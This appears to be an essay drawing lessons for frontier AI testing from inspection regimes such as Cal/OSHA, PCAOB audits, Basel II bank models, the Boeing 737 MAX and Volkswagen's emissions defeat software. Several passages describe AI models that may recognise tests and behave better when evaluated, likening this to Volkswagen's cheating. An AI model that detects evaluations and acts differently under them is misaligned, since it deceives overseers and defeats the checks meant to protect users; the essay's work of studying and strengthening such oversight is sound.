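From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety regulator, Cal/OSHA, chose some workplaces in dangerous industries at random for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 that were eligible but not chosen. Each uninspected workplace was in the same industry and region as its inspected counterpart and as close as possible in size.

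Choosing workplaces to inspect at random removes two errors in measuring the effect of inspections, which Levine (2012) described in testimony to a congressional subcommittee. Inspectors often visit workplaces that have just had an accident, so inspected workplaces can look more dangerous than others. Injury rates also tend to fall after a sudden spike, so a visit after an accident can appear to cause an improvement that would have happened anyway.

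The researchers also had to choose their injury data carefully, because inspectors often make American employers keep fuller injury logs. In the late 1980s, reported injury rates at very large factories more than doubled after the federal regulator fined a few of them millions of dollars for poor record-keeping. A study based on the logs could therefore wrongly conclude that inspections cause injuries. The researchers instead counted workers' compensation claims, because an inspection does not change the incentives for recording those.

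Inspected firms had 9.4 per cent fewer injuries than the others, and their injury costs were 26 per cent lower. Neither difference is likely to be due to chance, and the decline seemed to last for at least five years, the longest period studied. The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced employment or sales. However, they studied only single-site firms with at least ten employees, in hazardous industries in one state. They also could not measure how much the fear of an inspection improved safety at other firms.

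A larger study by the same researchers found a smaller effect. It covered 13,251 workplaces that entered a federal inspection lottery between 2001 and 2010. According to Arnold Ventures, which funded the work, selected workplaces had 3 per cent fewer serious injuries over the next few years, a result just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07). Incomplete inspections reduced the contrast between the groups, as did inspections outside the lottery selection: only about 80 per cent of selected workplaces got an inspection, while 24 per cent of those not selected in a given year got one within the next three years.

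The published version, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), estimates that an actual inspection reduces serious injuries by 9 per cent, or 2.4 injuries, over five years. That estimate is probably higher because it covers a longer period and allows for the blurring. Together, the studies are good evidence that inspections prevent injuries, though the reduction could be anywhere from a few per cent to about a tenth. Johnson and colleagues also calculated that the regulator could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by sending inspectors where they would help most, so purely random selection would prevent fewer injuries than good targeting.

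Levine's testimony also explains why a safety certificate can look more effective than it is. Members of a voluntary federal safety programme have injury rates far below their industries' averages, but firms need a below-average rate to join and stay in. Suppose 100 average firms adopt a safety method that does nothing. Two years later, some will have fewer injuries by luck, and only those firms can join. The members' records will then show an improvement that the method did not cause. A certificate that only attack-resistant AI agents can earn would have the same problem.

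### Inspections of company auditors

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) oversees the auditors of American public companies under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Each year its inspectors pick some of an audit firm's past audits, usually the riskier ones, and check whether the auditors gathered enough evidence for their opinions.

DeFond and Lennox (2015), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, studied 13,933 audit reports on internal controls, the procedures that companies use to keep errors out of their accounts. An auditor who finds a serious weakness must issue an adverse opinion. Auditors did so more often after PCAOB inspectors criticised their work on controls. The predicted chance of an adverse opinion was 2.0 per cent when inspectors had found fault with 2.7 per cent of an audit firm's inspected audits, and 5.2 per cent when they had found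 fault with 38.5 per cent.

Two results make it less likely that the auditors simply became more cautious and started criticising sound companies too. Auditors became more likely to issue adverse opinions to companies whose accounts later needed correction, and the PCAOB's criticism of other parts of the auditors' work had no clear effect on these opinions. But the PCAOB did not choose which audits to inspect at random, and DeFond and Lennox measured auditors' warnings, not whether the companies then fixed their controls.

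Some governments barred the PCAOB from inspecting auditors in their countries, so foreign auditors open to inspection can be compared with those who were not. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, found that auditors open to inspection reported more control weaknesses and more doubts about clients' survival, and that their clients manipulated earnings less. The two groups of auditors had shown no observable difference before inspections began.

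Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2019), in *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, found that share prices responded almost 20 per cent more strongly to a given amount of earnings news after PCAOB oversight began. This suggests that investors trusted the reported earnings more, though they could have been wrong to. Two of the three researchers had held positions at the PCAOB.

Analysis from the audit industry leaves it unclear how much the inspectors' findings matter. NACD, an association of company directors, reports that the PCAOB judged about 31 per cent of 4,668 audits deficient between 2009 and 2022, but that only 37 of the 4,668 led to a major correction of a company's accounts. Many of the deficient audits may have been of accurate accounts, or some accounts may have contained errors that nobody found and so were never corrected. The evidence that inspections changed auditors' work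 is therefore stronger than the evidence that they reduced investors' losses.

### When the company knows what the inspector will check

The case of KPMG, one of the four largest audit firms, shows why the PCAOB keeps its choice of audits secret until it notifies the firm. PCAOB inspectors had found deficiencies in 23 of the 50 KPMG audits they examined in their 2013 inspections. KPMG then hired a member of the team that inspected it, who brought confidential documents with him. In 2016, senior staff obtained the list of audits due for inspection and had colleagues revise the files, although KPMG had already issued its opinions. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019), the firm's inspection results improved substantially.

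Such results can be misleading. Suppose 40 of a firm's 100 audits are flawed. Inspectors who choose ten at random will find about four flawed ones. If the firm learns in advance which ten they will choose and repairs them, the inspectors will find none, even though about 36 of the other 90 are still flawed.

KPMG's staff also cheated on internal training exams. They shared answers, and some changed the settings on the firm's server so they could pass with fewer than a quarter of the answers correct.

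Predictable checks can affect how people work even when nobody cheats. Aobdia and Petacchi's *The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort* examines large audit firms' inspections of their own work, which staff can often anticipate. Teams put extra effort into the audits that were going to be inspected, and there was some evidence that the clients' accounts improved that year. Teams returned to their earlier level of effort after a good rating but worked harder on the client's later audits after a bad one. An AI developer that prepares intensively for a pre-launch test could similarly have a safer model on the day of the test but give it less attention afterwards.

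### German banks' approved risk models

From 2007, international rules known as Basel II let banks use their own models to calculate how much capital they needed to absorb losses. Banks had to hold more capital against loans with a higher estimated chance of default. Supervisors had to approve each model, and a bank had to show that it had used the model internally for at least three years. After approval, the bank had to validate the model every year and adjust it if its estimates did not match actual defaults. No frontier AI developer faces such detailed requirements.

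Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, checked the results using German loan records from 2008 to 2012. Of 1,603 banks, 45 had adopted the new approach, including the largest. They moved their loans to it in stages, as supervisors approved each model. A firm could therefore have loans from two banks when only one bank's estimate of the firm's default risk determined the capital requirement for its loan. Both banks estimated the chance that the firm would default within a year, but the estimates that affected capital were 22 to 29 per cent lower.

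Loans under approved models defaulted slightly more often than the same banks' other loans, and borrowers paid higher interest on them, an average of 8.8 per cent against 7.9. Behn and colleagues take the higher rates as a sign that the banks knew about the risk. They calculate that if the capital requirement had reflected actual defaults, the banks would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for these loans, an increase of 76 per cent.

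The bias could have arisen without the banks falsifying anything. Their estimates for existing borrowers did not fall when the loans moved to the new rules. But the bias was worse for loans made after the reform than for those made just before it, and it was greatest where a low estimate saved the most capital. Behn and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to influence it. JPMorgan's traders had a similar incentive to favor a low risk figure in 2012.

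Annual validation at a single bank could easily miss a bias of this size. If 1,000 firms each have a 0.38 per cent chance of default, the median estimate in the study, about four will default in a year. A model whose estimates are 25 per cent too low would predict about three, and no validator could draw a conclusion from one extra default. The approved models also ranked firms from safe to risky better than the others did, so a validator who checked only the ranking would have judged them favourably.

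The missing condition was independent measurement. The bank that gained from a low estimate also produced it, and the supervisor's approval did not correct the bias. The researchers found the bias by comparing different banks' estimates for the same firm, using records the central bank collected. Their study is not a randomised experiment, and they acknowledge other possible interpretations. But supervisors approved the best-performing models first, which should have made the approved estimates look more accurate, not less.

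### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies American aircraft and delegates some of that work to manufacturers' employees. It certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes how a faulty sensor in each aircraft made flight-control software called MCAS push the nose down repeatedly. Each aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS acted on the reading from only one.

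The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (2021) concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. Yet the FAA did not completely understand Boeing's safety assessments of the MCAS software until after the first crash. AINonline's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021) reports that Boeing had not submitted certification documents about changes to the software, and that key FAA engineers said they did not know about the changes. In some cases, Boeing employees who represented the FAA did not tell the agency about safety concerns. Business Jet Traveler reports that one of them raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016, including one about repeated MCAS activation, but did not pass them on to the FAA.

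The inspector general found that Boeing's arrangements did not ensure that these employees were independent enough. The FAA also lacked access to the facts, since it relied on Boeing to tell it what had changed. Someone who knew how the final version of MCAS worked could have proposed an obvious test scenario in which the one sensor it relied on gives a false reading.

The House report, by Democratic staff, treats the crashes of a compliant aircraft as proof that the regulatory system is "fundamentally flawed". Two crashes are too few to establish how often delegation fails, and the inspector general noted that the FAA has historically had an excellent safety record. But the crashes do show that an outside checker can misunderstand a product even when everyone follows the procedure. An AI evaluator could misunderstand a model in the same way if it tests an early snapshot and learns about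 later changes only when the developer mentions them.

### Volkswagen's diesel cars

American regulators tested cars' exhaust in a laboratory, where a driver followed a published pattern of speeds with the car's wheels turning on rollers. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that recognised this test from clues such as the position of the steering wheel, which barely moves during the test. The software turned the pollution controls fully on during the test and reduced them on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that about 11 million cars worldwide had such software.

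Researchers at West Virginia University uncovered the problem by putting measuring equipment in cars and driving them on ordinary roads. Their results, published in 2014, showed one Volkswagen emitting 15 to 35 times the emissions limit and another 5 to 20 times, although both had passed in the laboratory. Volkswagen first blamed technical faults and recalled cars for a software update. California's regulator tested the updated cars and still found high emissions. Volkswagen confessed only after regulators made clear they would not certify its diesel models for the next year without a proper explanation.

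The laboratory test failed because it was predictable. It measured the right pollutant accurately, but repeating it would have given the same misleading result. Engineers programmed this deception deliberately, whereas an AI model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. That makes the AI problem harder to investigate, because there may be no specific code behind the behaviour and no engineer who can admit to writing it. The remedy for the emissions test was to measure vehicles in ordinary use, and the European Union has since added road tests to its approval process.

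### Audits as rituals

Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditing often produces comfort instead of knowledge. He was writing mainly about Britain, where auditing had spread from company accounts to hospitals, universities and environmental management. Auditors cannot observe everything a large organisation does, so they check its systems of control, such as whether a procedure exists and whether someone signed the form. The organisation then puts its effort into being easy to audit. Power called such audits "rituals of verification". When a scandal shows that auditors missed something, people usually demand more auditing, so failures rarely discredit the practice.

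The 737 MAX and KPMG's revised files fit this description well, but the California study does not, because its evidence that injuries fell comes from insurance records that the inspectors had no part in writing. Someone defending Power's argument could reply that a safety inspector looks at the machines as well as the records, and so is not an auditor in Power's sense.

The PCAOB is therefore a better test of the argument, because its inspectors are several steps from the danger. They check auditors, who check the controls meant to keep a company's accounts accurate. DeFond and Lennox found that the extra adverse opinions were related to which companies' accounts were wrong, which would be unlikely if outside checks at that distance changed only paperwork. Fees at the larger audit firms also rose after critical inspections, which suggests that the auditors were doing more work. So audits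 need not become rituals, though the KPMG case shows how easily a firm can slip back into treating them that way.

Power's argument is most useful as a warning that a check becomes easier to satisfy on paper as more layers separate it from the thing that could hurt someone. The Illinois audit, which checks whether a developer followed the law and its own framework, is several layers from the model. An attack test acts on the system itself, so it is harder to pass with good documents alone. But the Volkswagen case shows that a direct test can also become a ritual if the product can detect that it is being tested.

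### What the successes share

The California and PCAOB inspections share several conditions, and each failure lacked at least one of them. Because the cases come from different industries, and the successes had most of the conditions at once, we can't tell from them which condition matters most or whether any is necessary.

| Condition | Where it held | Where it was missing | Frontier AI testing now |
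|---|---|---|---|
| Someone other than the company measures the outcome | Compensation claims in California | German banks' default estimates | Partly: outsiders measure attack success, but developers hold most records of real use |
| The company can't predict what the checker will examine | California's random selection; the PCAOB's secret list | KPMG's inspections in 2016; Volkswagen's laboratory tests | Mostly missing: many tests happen just before a launch, and models may recognise them |
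| Bad findings have consequences | Penalties for unsafe employers; PCAOB sanctions | New York's hiring audits | Weak: few rules attach a penalty to a bad test result |
| The checker can examine the real product | Cal/OSHA's visits to workplaces | The FAA's review of MCAS | Improving, through embedded assessments at a few companies |
| The checker does not depend on the company | Government inspectors; the PCAOB | Boeing employees acting for the FAA | Government testers largely meet it; private evaluators still need the developer's permission |

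AI testing comes closest to having a measurable outcome, since records can often show whether an attack succeeded. But the German banks show that a company can understate a figure when it calculates the figure itself and gains from a low one. Outside testers could guard against this with the kind of comparison that exposed the banks. Several teams would measure the same model separately, and the testers would investigate if the developer's figure was consistently the lowest.

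Unpredictability is probably the easiest condition to add. Anyone can buy access to a public AI model through an ordinary account, much as the West Virginia researchers could drive an ordinary car. A tester could test the model on a random day months after launch, using tasks that look like normal work, and the developer would have no chance to prepare. However, a tester who attacks a model through an ordinary account may lose the account under the developer's terms of use. The legal "safe harbors" that Brundage and colleagues recommend for good-faith safety research would help. Surprise checks on models that a company uses only internally would still require the company's consent or a law.

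Consequences are harder to impose without a regulator. Brundage and colleagues also recommend an overseer for AI auditors, which could punish careless auditors but not a developer that ignores a careful one. In the Volkswagen case, an accurate measurement led only to a recall that left emissions high, and the company confessed when it stood to lose its permission to sell cars.

The workplace inspections also had the advantage that people already knew how to fix much of what the inspectors found. An oversight body cannot supply that knowledge. If a saw has no guard, the employer can fit one. Some AI weaknesses have similar repairs, such as software that limits whom a payment assistant can pay. Developers have no equally reliable repair for a model that behaves better when it recognises a test, so an inspector could report the problem accurately and the developer could still be unable to fix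 it.
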